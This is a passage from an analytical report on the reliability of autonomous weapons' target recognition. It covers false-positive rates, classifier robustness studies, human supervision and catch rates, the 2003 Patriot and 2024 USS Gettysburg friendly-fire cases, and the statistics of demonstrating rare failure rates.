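| 0.001 | 62% | 3% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 25% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 84% | 84% |

Jacques found that mission success drops rapidly once the rate of false attacks exceeds about 0.01 per square kilometre. According to him, earlier analyses had shown that this rate was the most critical single factor in these munitions' success. The rate depends on the place as well as the weapon. A munition searching for a Scud missile launcher in the desert will make far fewer false attacks than one searching for a command van around a highway intersection.

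An army has a selfish reason to reduce false attacks, since each one wastes a munition, but beyond a certain point reducing them also makes the munition less likely to attack the real target. Kish and colleagues calculated the threshold that gives the best chance of attacking one target among about 25 false ones. At that threshold, the munition attacks the target 53.5 percent of the time and a false target 31.8 percent of the time. When they capped the chance of a false attack at 20 percent, the chance of attacking the target fell to 48.3 percent. A designer interested only in military results would reject that cap, so someone else has to impose it.

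Kish and colleagues also let the threshold change during the flight. Without a cap, the best strategy was to lower the threshold as the search went on, until the munition would accept almost anything as a target. They call this a "go for broke" tactic. It makes military sense when a munition is about to run out of search area, but the munition would be much more likely to misidentify people in the last few kilometres than near the start. In this example, varying the threshold improved the chance of attacking the target by at most 3.4 percent over a constant one, so an authority could forbid the tactic with little loss of military effectiveness.

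Having a second munition confirm each target should reduce false attacks, but by less than it would if the two munitions' errors were independent. Jacques gives an example with three types of non-target, which make up 60, 10 and 30 percent of all non-targets. The software mistakes them for targets 5, 10 and 20 percent of the time respectively, for an average error rate of 10 percent. If one munition has already mistaken an object for a target, the object probably belongs to a type that is easy to mistake, so the chance that a second munition makes the same error rises to 14.5 percent. Both would be wrong about 1.45 percent of non-targets, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent.

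Identical software could make misidentification much worse. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. If one munition misidentifies a certain bus as a rocket launcher, every munition in the batch will probably do the same, so their agreement is poor evidence that it is a rocket launcher.

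### Kinds of unintended target

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 demonstration of targeting software by a maker of military sensors. An executive boasted that the software could tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but in the demonstration video it marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Each mark would count as one false positive, even though firing at the tree would probably waste a missile and firing at the person would probably kill them.

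Unintended targets include friendly forces, civilians and protected objects such as hospitals, decoys, and empty ground where the software detected a target that was not there. If two systems each misclassify 200 of the same 10,000 non-targets as targets, both have a false positive rate of 2%.

| Kind of non-target | Number examined | Errors, system A | Errors, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly vehicles | 1,000 | 2 | 20 |
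| Civilian vehicles and protected objects | 5,000 | 8 | 150 |
| Decoys | 1,000 | 150 | 20 |
| Patches of empty ground | 3,000 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 200 (2%) |

The pooled false-positive rates are identical, but system B would attack 17 times as many friendly and civilian objects. The pooled rate also stops being valid when the mix of non-targets changes. In a city with 10,000 civilian vehicles and no decoys, system A would attack 16 of them and system B 300. Jacques's full formula for the false target attack rate avoids this problem by giving each type of non-target its own density and error rate and adding up the results. He notes that this also lets an analyst estimate collateral damage to civilian vehicles.

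Weighting the errors is one way to reflect the difference in harm. If an attack on a friendly or civilian object counts 100 points and an attack on a decoy or empty ground counts one, system A scores 1,190 and system B 17,030. Choosing 100 is as much a moral judgement as a technical one, and any fixed weight allows trade-offs that few people would accept. For example, a software update that prevented 150 attacks on decoys but caused one more attack on an ambulance would improve system A's score.

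Separate limits prevent this. An authority might allow errors on 5 percent of decoys but on only 0.1 percent of civilian vehicles. Both systems would then fail, because system A's error rate for civilian vehicles and protected objects is 0.16 percent. However, each limit needs its own evidence, and the strictest limits need the most. Separate limits are still better for people and protected objects, but weighting is good enough for comparing errors that only waste ammunition.

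Under MIL-STD-882E, an attack on an occupied ambulance has Catastrophic severity because it could kill, while a $150,000 missile wasted on a decoy would be a Marginal loss. A programme that combined both errors into a single "unintended target" hazard would have to give the entry the higher severity, and the risk matrix would not show which kind of error was common.

The Department of Defense's 2021 guide covers friendly and unintended targets in one precept, which says designers should "minimize the potential" for firing on either but sets no rate. When no human operator is watching, the design must include features that prevent such attacks. The guide also recommends time-stamping the sensor data used to select targets, which would let the software reject an old report of an enemy vehicle at a crossroads where a friendly one has since stopped.

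Designers can also teach the software what common non-targets look like. In Jacques's model, software with no template for a school bus has to classify it as either one of the targets or clutter. With a template, it can classify the bus correctly. This should reduce errors, but only for objects that the designers anticipated.

### New terrain, weather and camouflage

All these calculations assume that detection and false-positive rates measured in tests hold in the field, but recent experiments suggest that they often do not.

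Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this for synthetic aperture radar, which images the ground in any weather, day or night. The data came from ATRNet-STAR, a collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained a network on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on factory, urban and woodland scenes. To find out which parts of the image the network relied on, Shaya repeated the experiment once with the vehicle blanked out and once with everything outside the vehicle's immediate area blanked out.

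| What the network saw | Accuracy on familiar scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle area only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

On familiar scenes, the network could identify three quarters of the vehicles from the background alone, compared with 2.5 percent for random guessing. On new scenes, the background caused errors, and hiding it improved the results by 8 percentage points.

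The older standard test has the same weakness. On MSTAR, a set of 1990s radar images of ten military vehicles, the network was 99.1 percent accurate on whole images and 73.3 percent accurate with the vehicle removed. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the newer dataset, found that more than half of studies in the field still relied on MSTAR. A manufacturer's claim of 99 percent accuracy on this test is very little evidence of how its weapon would perform in another country.

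Accuracy also depends on the radar's viewing angle. Shaya found that accuracy was at least 71 percent, and usually higher, at the downward angles used in training. It averaged 57 percent when the angle differed from the nearest training angle by 15 degrees, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees.

Snow can cancel nearly all the benefit of training an image classifier on military vehicles. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested models on photographs of 18 classes of military vehicle, covered with increasing amounts of simulated snow, rain and other obstructions. Training the final layer of one general-purpose model on military vehicles raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88.0 percent. But averaged over all levels of snow, from none to complete cover, the original model kept 54 percent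 of its clear-picture accuracy and the trained one only 36 percent, which works out to an average accuracy of about 30 percent before training and 32 percent after.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors trained on civilian pictures. The test used 3,316 new video frames from military sites in France and Norway, with rain, snow and trees in the way. Detectors were scored by average precision, which rises as a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. The best detector reached 29.3 percent. On a stricter version of the score, none exceeded 10 percent for small objects seen from the air. The scoring was a little harsh, because a detector lost marks if its outline of a tank left out the gun barrel. But the task was easy in one respect, because tanks and civilian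 cars both counted as "vehicle".

Camouflage also makes detectors less reliable. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 15 classes of uncamouflaged military vehicle. It performed substantially worse on 303 real pictures of camouflaged ones. They then used image-generating AI to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures. This raised the average precision by 20.1 points for vehicles covered in foliage and 14.4 points for those under netting, but only 4.4 points for multi-spectral camouflage, the type for which they had the fewest real examples. Artificial pictures can therefore restore much of the lost performance if the designers know what kind of camouflage to expect.

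None of these accuracy figures can be used directly in the formula for wrong engagements. Shaya's new scenes contained only civilian vehicles, van Woerden and colleagues used only military ones, and Liezenga and colleagues did not separate the two. A safety authority needs to know how often the software mistakes a bus for a tank, and software that often confuses two models of van might still rarely make that error. These experiments are good evidence that test results do not carry over to new conditions, but they don't show how much the false-positive rate rises.

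Software that meets the 5 percent limit on the test range can exceed it elsewhere. Suppose it has a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent on the range, but in a new region detection falls to 60 percent and the false-positive rate rises to 0.5 percent. Among the same 1,000 objects, the fleet now makes 6 correct and about 5 wrong engagements, so 45 percent are wrong even though the software still classifies 99 percent of the objects correctly.

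An enemy can cause such changes on purpose. Hiding real targets lowers the detection rate, which raises the wrong share even if the software makes no more mistakes than before. If camouflage halved detection in the example that met the limit, the share would rise from 5 to about 10 percent. Decoys add non-targets built to resemble targets. If the enemy added twenty decoys and the software mistook half of them for targets, the share would rise to more than 50 percent, though most of the wrong engagements would hurt nobody.

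Testing more objects does not fully solve this. Sparrow and colleagues point out that statistical sampling works only if testers know how often each situation will occur in use, and they probably won't know this for autonomous systems, "even in the absence of an adversary".

### Limits, predefined targets and abstention

If the software cannot be made good enough, the army can restrict how it uses the weapon. Each restriction affects a different part of the formula.

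| Restriction | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Smaller area | Lowers N, and also T if it leaves out targets |
| Shorter time | Lowers N, and keeps the estimates of T and N from going out of date |
| Narrower class of targets | Lowers f and T |
| Predefined targets only | Lowers N if a person has chosen individual targets; changes nothing if the person has only named a class |
| Abstaining when confidence is low | Lowers f and d |

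Searching a smaller area reduces the share of engagements that are wrong only if that area contains a higher proportion of targets. Randomly halving the 1,000-object area would, on average, halve both correct and wrong engagements, so two thirds would still be wrong. But if scouts report that 8 of the 10 targets are in a wood with 92 other objects, and the fleet searches only there, it makes 7.6 correct engagements and 1.8 wrong ones. The share that are wrong falls from 68 to 19 percent with the same software.

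Kish and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the munition searches outwards from the target's approximate position. When they let it search to ten times the standard deviation of the position error and capped the chance of a false attack at 20 percent, the threshold had to be so strict that the munition attacked the target less than 6 percent of the time. By their formulas, stopping at a fifth of that radius would give a 54 percent chance of attacking the target and a 19 percent chance of a false attack. An area limit can therefore make a weapon both safer and more effective when the army knows roughly where the target is.

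A time limit also reduces the area that a moving weapon can cover, and it can stop the weapon from searching after its targets have left. If an enemy column drives out of a valley while the weapon is still searching, T falls to zero and every later engagement is wrong, however good the software is. The Department of Defense recommends that an operator's approval of a target expire after a period that suits the mission.

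Narrowing the class of targets reduces misidentification if the remaining targets are distinctive. Few civilian vehicles look like a tank with its turret and gun, but many look like an army truck. Removing trucks from the target list would lower the false-positive rate considerably, though the army would have to leave enemy trucks alone or attack them another way.

The precept that software should engage only targets an authorized human has "predefined" can mean two things in the formula. If an operator has picked out three vehicles, the software only has to find those three again, probably among a few dozen nearby objects. If the operator has predefined "tanks", the software still has to classify every object in the area, and the share of wrong engagements is the same as without the precept. The Department's more detailed advice favours the stricter meaning, under which a human operator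 should validate targets the software has selected. If communications fail, the weapon should not select targets that no operator has already chosen. It should also stop selecting targets if it detects a fault in its target classification.

Abstention means the software makes no decision about an object when its confidence is too low. The Department suggests setting confidence boundaries for machine-learning models, rejecting any prediction outside them, and returning the decision to a human. Suppose the software in the original example abstained on 30 percent of the targets and 90 percent of the non-targets that it would otherwise have attacked. It would make about 6.7 correct and 2 wrong engagements by itself, so the share of wrong engagements would fall to 23 percent. It would also refer about 21 objects to an operator, most of them non-targets.

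This works only if the software assigns lower confidence to its wrong identifications, which is doubtful for unfamiliar objects. In another of Shaya's experiments, the network was trained on images of most vehicle types at the test angle, but of ten types only at an angle 45 degrees away. It correctly identified 9 percent of the test images of those ten types and mislabeled 89.5 percent as types it had been trained on at the test angle. Shaya warns that such gaps in training data lead to confident misidentifications, although the experiment did not measure confidence.

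Shaya therefore proposes a rule that does not depend on the software's confidence. The radar's angle is always known, so the system can compare it with the angles in its library for each type of vehicle and refer the image to an analyst if the difference is too large. The same approach could cover other conditions that a sensor can measure independently, such as snowfall or distance, but it could not detect a type of vehicle missing from the library.

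A weapon can also wait and look again before firing. According to Brookings, Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, has proposed that uncrewed systems accept more risk to themselves and move closer to check whether a threat is real. A closer look can raise the detection rate and lower the false-positive rate at the same time, which moving the threshold cannot do. The army may lose some machines this way, but using crewed vehicles for the same check would risk their crews.

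## What human supervision does to the error rate

An operator who reviews each target before the weapon fires is a second check on the software. Suppose 2 percent of the targets that the software proposes are wrong, and the operator catches 90 percent of those. Only 0.2 percent of proposals then end in a wrong engagement. If time pressure lowers the catch rate to 50 percent, the figure rises to 1 percent. The general formula is:

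Wrong engagements per proposal = share of proposals that are wrong × (1 − catch rate)

The 2 percent here is a share of proposals, not a false-positive rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 objects with 10 targets, about two thirds of the proposals were wrong. If an operator caught 90 percent of the wrong proposals, 17 percent of the engagements would still be wrong. If the operator caught only half of them, about half of the engagements would be wrong.

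### When the operator repeats the software's mistake

Multiplying the software's error rate by the operator's assumes that the two are independent, meaning that the operator catches the software's mistakes as reliably as any other wrong target. This is often untrue, because the operator usually sees the target on a display that the same software controls. If an old radar report puts an enemy symbol over a friendly truck, the operator sees the same wrong symbol.

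Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong, and a quarter of the wrong ones come from bad data that also appears on the operator's screen. The operator cannot catch those 5 and misses 10 percent of the other 15, so 6.5 wrong engagements go ahead. If the operator missed only 10 percent of all 20, the total would be 2. A second, equally good operator at the same screen would only reduce the total from 6.5 to just over 5. A separate source of information, such as a radio call to troops near the target, could help far more.

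Operators who trust a system too much catch fewer of its mistakes, even when the screen shows enough to reveal them. In a 2018 report for the research organization CNA (formerly the Center for Naval Analyses), Larry Lewis warns that automating the earlier steps of targeting can lead operators to accept a computer's recommendations without question. He compares this to drivers who rely entirely on a Tesla "autopilot" that cannot safely drive by itself.

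Better software could therefore lead to more wrong engagements. If an update cuts the share of wrong proposals from 2 to 1 percent, but the operator relaxes and the catch rate falls from 90 to 60 percent, wrong engagements rise from 0.2 to 0.4 percent of proposals. Testers should measure the catch rate on the software's actual mistakes, using the real display, with long runs of correct proposals in between. An operator who can reject nearly any photograph of a bus may do much worse with the few buses that the software misclassified as targets.

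### Approval before firing and veto during operation

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, separates systems that stop and wait for a person's approval from those that carry on unless a person intervenes. The difference matters when the operator does nothing, perhaps because there is no time or the radio link is down.

Suppose the operator has time to judge only 600 of the 1,000 proposals. Among those 600, the operator rejects 90 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones.

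| | Approval before firing | Veto during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals the operator has no time to judge | Weapon holds fire | Weapon fires |
| Correct engagements | 559 | 951 |
| Wrong engagements | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| Wrong share of engagements | 0.2% | 1% |

With the same operator and software, a veto leads to nearly eight times as many wrong engagements as required approval, but also 70 percent more correct ones. If the targets are missiles heading for a crowded ship, failing to fire at 392 of them would probably lead to more deaths than eight extra mistakes. Requiring approval is much easier to justify in a town, where the wrong targets are likely to be civilians and firing at most of the right ones can wait.

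Scharre notes that approval protects people only if the operator has enough information to make a real decision. The same is true of a veto. In his example, a steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger in a self-driving car "merely the illusion of control" in dense traffic at highway speed. An attentive driver in a slow car might use the same wheel to prevent an accident or at least limit the damage.

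### Measures of supervision

| Measure | What it records | How to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Wrong proposals that the operator stops | Share of all wrong proposals |
| Wrongful vetoes | Correct proposals that the operator stops | Share of all correct proposals |
| Time to notice | Time from the first wrong action until someone recognizes it as wrong | Each failure, with the slowest cases shown |
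| Time to stop | Time from that recognition until the stop takes effect | Each failure, with the slowest cases shown |
| Engagements before the stop | Engagements completed between the first wrong action and the effective stop | Number per failure, right and wrong separately |

An army should always publish the catch rate with the rate of wrongful vetoes, because an operator who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. To measure either rate, it needs to know whether the operator should have approved each proposal, which is easier to determine in an exercise than in combat. If an operator approves a wrong target and nobody inspects the wreck, the army may log the error as a success.

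The delay before a weapon stops is the time the operator takes to notice a failure plus the time needed to decide, send the stop order and have it take effect. Suppose a vehicle fires at a wrong target and then fires again every 20 seconds. If the operator takes 30 seconds to notice and another 15 to stop the weapon, the vehicle will have fired three times, even though the stop button worked. A missile already in flight adds to the delay unless the crew can abort it. If nobody notices a failure until the mission ends, the record should give the time from the failure to the end of the mission as the time to notice.

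### How much damage a weapon can do before someone stops it

Scharre argues that the risk of an autonomous weapon depends on how often it fails and on how much damage it can do before a person corrects it, which he calls its damage potential. Damage potential rises with the weapon's power, rate of fire and ammunition supply, the area it can reach, and the time until somebody can step in.

His main example compares weapons that attack radars. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose position the crew knows or suspects. Harpy is a loitering munition that can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. A fault that made both misidentify civilian objects as enemy radars would be more dangerous in Harpy, because it has more time and space to find a wrong target. Each Harpy can hit only one target, but a fully autonomous drone with several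 missiles could keep hitting wrong targets until it had no missiles left. If an operator had to approve each shot, they could refuse further shots after the first mistake.

All these weapons could use the same sensor and software, so a test of the software alone might give them identical error rates.

Suppose an army sends out 20 of the hypothetical robotic vehicles, each of which makes 6 engagements an hour, and 2 percent of the engagements are wrong. If it takes half an hour to stop them, they make 60 engagements in that time, and an average of 1.2 are wrong. The next table also shows what happens if a fault makes half of all engagements wrong. Each vehicle carries four missiles, so the fleet runs out after 40 minutes.

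| Time until the fleet stops | Engagements | Wrong, at 2 percent | Wrong, if a fault affects half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 60 | 1.2 | 30 |
| 40 minutes or more | 80 | 1.6 | 40 |

A quick stop prevents about one wrong engagement if the software is working normally, but 25 if it has a serious fault. Carrying fewer missiles also limits the damage and, unlike a stop order, does not depend on a radio link.

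An average error rate can hide the danger of many errors happening at once. Suppose two fleets each carry out 60 engagements per half-hour. In the first, each engagement independently has a 2 percent chance of being wrong. In the second, all 60 engagements are wrong in one half-hour out of 50, and none are wrong in the other 49. Both fleets average 1.2 wrong engagements per half-hour, but only the second is likely to destroy a friendly column.

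Scharre thinks people are less prone to this kind of mass failure than machines with shared flaws, because people in the same situation often reach different conclusions. He accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than a human-controlled one, but argues that the rare failure could be catastrophic. An authority should therefore set a limit on the worst plausible failure as well as on the average.

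People do not always err independently, though. Operators who share a control room, display and training can all believe the same wrong thing, as has happened in air defence.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Fox News reported that a Patriot system also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response.

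The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to an air base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003 (some reports give the 23rd). The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and was therefore a threat to the battery itself. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's IFF ("identification friend or foe") equipment, which answers radio queries from friendly forces, had also failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it appeared to the crew to be working normally.

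The battery was in "autonomous mode" because parts of its communications system had not yet reached the region. FlightGlobal also described the operators as newly trained. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was operating without the rest of the air defence network, though soldiers still made the decision to fire.

According to The Cove, three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction. The crew might have had time to ask another unit about the contact if their battery had been connected to one.

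A minister told parliament that the British board of inquiry found the battery had misidentified the Tornado while following its self-defence rules of engagement (Hansard, 2004). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* lists several contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and crew training, the battery's autonomous operation, and its IFF procedures.

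The American aircraft was one of two Navy F/A-18Cs returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad on 2 April. In Lewis's account for CNA, an E-3C radar aircraft had tracked both jets and reported them as friendly. The Patriot system also tracked them, but as unknown aircraft, and did not match its tracks to the E-3C's. It then misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area the battery was defending. The operator ordered the firing units into "operate" mode without examining the track, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later.

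Both aircraft were unintended targets. The Tornado shootdown was not an inadvertent firing, because the crew had authority to shoot in self-defence and meant to shoot. The F/A-18 case is less clear. The operator had authority to change the mode, and the track met the system's criteria for an attack. But if the operator did not realize that the change would launch a missile within seconds, nobody deliberately gave the command to fire, and the event was also an inadvertent firing.

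Supervision failed differently in the two cases. The Tornado's IFF was silent and the battery was cut off, so the battery's operators had little independent information to check the computer against. In the F/A-18 case, the correct identification was available, but the operator had not been looking at it. Better communications might have saved the Tornado, but saving the F/A-18 would also have required a change in the operator's habits.

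A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot's performance and concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. It also criticized poor combat identification and the failure to combine the Patriot's data with data from other sensors. The board wrote that the problem was "not exactly a surprise", in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, and the board was puzzled that nobody had ever fixed it properly.

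The board nevertheless called the Patriot a "substantial success", because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. On those figures, two of the eleven objects it shot down, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The ship's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles from the Houthis, a Yemeni group that had been attacking the carrier's strike group. The crew of one jet ejected before a missile destroyed it. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. A third jet was on the ship's list of targets, but the ship's crew did not fire at it, according to Air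 Force Times (2025).

An official told TWZ that the strike group also shot down two anti-ship missiles and two attack drones in the same period (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*). If those were its only other engagements, a third of the objects it fired at were its own aircraft.

Nearly every source of information that could have corrected the mistake was faulty or missing. The Gettysburg's IFF equipment had broken down repeatedly, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of friendly aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. Sailors aboard believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, so when two contacts appeared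 with the label "unknown", it seemed they could not be friendly.

The Navy's investigators still put most of the blame on people. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. Sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not challenge the decision forcefully enough, according to passages of the investigation in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists a lack of joint training as a cause. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike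 group.

Air Force Times reports that the strike group's lawyer saw friendly tracks where the supposed missile was in the same minute that the first report of the engagement came in. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain, who could have intervened, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second launch, but he would have had only about a minute after the first to do so.

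Both jets were unintended targets, including the one that escaped. Neither launch was an inadvertent firing, because the captain had authority to fire and chose to. There was no unintended system operation either, since the launchers responded correctly to the crew's commands.

The case partly supports Scharre's worry about shared flaws, even though a person made the decision. A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF software problem also affected other warships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the ships' combat system. But the case weakens his contrast between machines and people, because a whole watch team held the same false belief.

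### Measuring outcomes across the whole targeting process

Lewis argues that international talks on autonomous weapons focus too much on the person who makes the final decision to fire. He wants states to concentrate on reducing what he calls "inadvertent engagements", most of which are deliberate shots at the wrong people. He says they should measure how often these happen and look for improvements at every stage of targeting, starting with planning.

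His evidence is that people with full control of a weapon often attack the wrong target. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 US casualties (17 percent). Such mistakes still happen with crewed aircraft. Phillips reported in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (2026) that "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft brought down an F-16 in the Middle East on 4 December.

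Time pressure does not explain all of Lewis's cases. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts studying the video told the crew that children were present, but the crew did not tell the troops who were deciding whether to attack. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles. After the first missiles had hit, the pilots saw people in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women often wear, and stopped firing. There were 23 civilian casualties.

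Drones are another reason not to judge a weapon by its features. They carry good cameras and precise missiles, but a study Lewis cites found that their rate of civilian casualty incidents in Afghanistan was ten times that of crewed aircraft. He attributes this to complicated command arrangements, poor information sharing and too much confidence in the technology. The finding applies only to that period and setting.

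Many of the remedies he recommends apply before the decision to fire. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan studied normal civilian activity before operations and positioned troops so that they would need heavy weapons less. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions. He also lists several earlier chances to prevent the Patriot from shooting down the F/A-18, such as setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and consulting a higher headquarters that might have understood the situation better.

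In the two-stage model, these measures reduce the share of wrong proposals instead of raising the catch rate. If hurried operators still catch only half of the wrong targets, cutting wrong proposals from 2 to 1 percent cuts wrong engagements from 1 to 0.5 percent.

Lewis makes a good case that a final human decision is not enough, but his incidents cannot show how much that decision helps. A list of accidents contains only the mistakes that people failed to catch. If operators stopped 90 percent of wrong attacks, every case on the list would still come from the other 10 percent. To estimate the share of wrong attacks that operators stop, an army would also have to record called-off attacks and check which of those targets were wrong.

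Outcome counts are also available only after weapons have harmed people. In Lewis's own history of the war in Afghanistan, the most effective reforms followed an incident in May 2009 that killed at least 26 civilians, more than seven years after US operations began. A new autonomous weapon has no combat record, so the decision whether to field it has to rely on other evidence. Catch rates and stopping times from exercises are available before anyone dies, as are equipment records. The Gettysburg's IFF and data link, for example, had been failing for weeks before the shootdown.

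However, measures of process can give false reassurance. The Patriot crew that killed the Tornado's two airmen was following its rules of engagement, and an inspector checking only for compliance might have passed it. Testing whether the exercise results hold in combat requires data on outcomes. Suppose that in exercises 2 percent of proposals are wrong and operators catch 90 percent of the wrong ones. The army should then expect about 2 wrong engagements per 1,000 proposals in combat. If it finds 10, either the software is proposing far more wrong targets than in the exercises, or the operators are catching only about half of them.

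## Showing by test and analysis that a rare event is rare

Error rates from exercises are only as good as the number of trials behind them, and a run of trials without a failure proves less than most people expect. Suppose a weapon fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below p, testers need so many trials that a weapon with rate p would have only a 5 percent chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

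n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small values of p, this is roughly 3 ÷ p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Flawless trials needed | Time at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 82 years |

One hundred flawless trials rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent. A weapon that failed in one trial out of 50 would have a 13 percent chance of passing all 100.

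Each failure during the test increases the number of trials needed. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials in total if one failure occurs and about 6,300 if two occur. A weapon that meets the requirement can also fail the test by chance. If its true rate is one in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. To have a 95 percent chance, its true rate would have to be about 58 times lower than the limit.

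Manufacturers therefore have a reason to try again, but repeated attempts raise the chance that a version passes by luck. If 20 versions of a program all have a failure rate exactly at the limit and the manufacturer tests each one separately, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. An authority should ask how many versions the manufacturer tested before the one that passed.

The same arithmetic applies to rates per hour. Showing fewer than one uncommanded turret movement per 10,000 powered hours takes about 30,000 powered hours without one. Ten of the hypothetical robotic vehicles running day and night would complete those hours in about four months. A low rate of inadvertent firing is much harder to show. The hypothetical fleet loads 2,000 missiles a year, so it would need 1,500 years without an inadvertent firing to show a rate below one per million missiles loaded.

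Testing target identification takes relatively few trials. In the earlier example with 10 targets among 1,000 objects, keeping wrong engagements to 5 percent required a false-positive rate of about one in 2,000. Showing that the rate is this low takes classifying about 6,000 non-targets without an error, and an army could photograph that many vehicles in a few weeks. But the pictures have to be independent. If the 6,000 pictures are video frames of only 60 vehicles, the evidence may be closer to 60 trials, which rule out only rates above about 5 percent. The pictures also have to resemble what the weapon will encounter in use, which no sample-size formula can ensure.

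### Why a fuze maker can defend one in a million

No fuze maker runs three million trials. If a fuze has two safety features that each fail in one fuze in 1,000, the maker can test each feature about 3,000 times and multiply the two failure rates, as in a fault tree. About 6,000 tests can then replace the three million, provided that the two features fail independently.

With physical parts, testers can also measure how close each part came to failing. Suppose a lock must hold against forces up to 600 newtons. If 30 locks pass a test at 600 newtons, testers can rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent. If testers instead pull each lock until it gives way, they may find that the locks release at 1,000 newtons on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The required 600 newtons is then eight standard deviations below the average, so failure from normal variation is extremely unlikely.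 However, 30 locks reveal little about the extremes, and a lock with a manufacturing defect may not follow the pattern at all.

Engineers cannot calculate a learned classifier's failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of separate parts, because the classifier uses the same millions of learned values for every image. A score far above the threshold is not a reliable safety margin either, because the network can give such a score to an unfamiliar object. Testers also have no physical law from which to predict how the score will change when it starts to snow.

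The contrast is weaker than it appears, because the fuze maker has not tested the most important assumption, that the two features fail independently. In the earlier example, a shared cause behind 1 percent of each feature's failures raised the fuze's failure rate to 11 times the limit. Ruling out a shared cause of 10 failures per million fuzes would take about 300,000 trials of complete fuzes. The one-in-a-million figure therefore rests mostly on an engineering argument. The argument is still good, because reviewers can check whether the two features respond to different physical conditions.

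Testers can partly break down a classifier's error rate too, by giving each type of non-target its own rate, as Jacques does. But this covers only the types that somebody thought to list, whereas a fuze's designers have far fewer physical conditions to consider.

### Simulation, second sensors and earlier evidence

One reply to this contrast is that simulation makes three million trials practical. If each takes a second, a hundred computers can finish them in about eight hours. But these trials measure only the failure rate inside the simulator. Suppose the real weapon fails once in 1,000 engagements because of glare that the simulator does not reproduce. Three million simulated trials would not reveal that fault. It takes about 3,000 real trials without a failure to show that such omissions cause failures in fewer than one engagement in 1,000.

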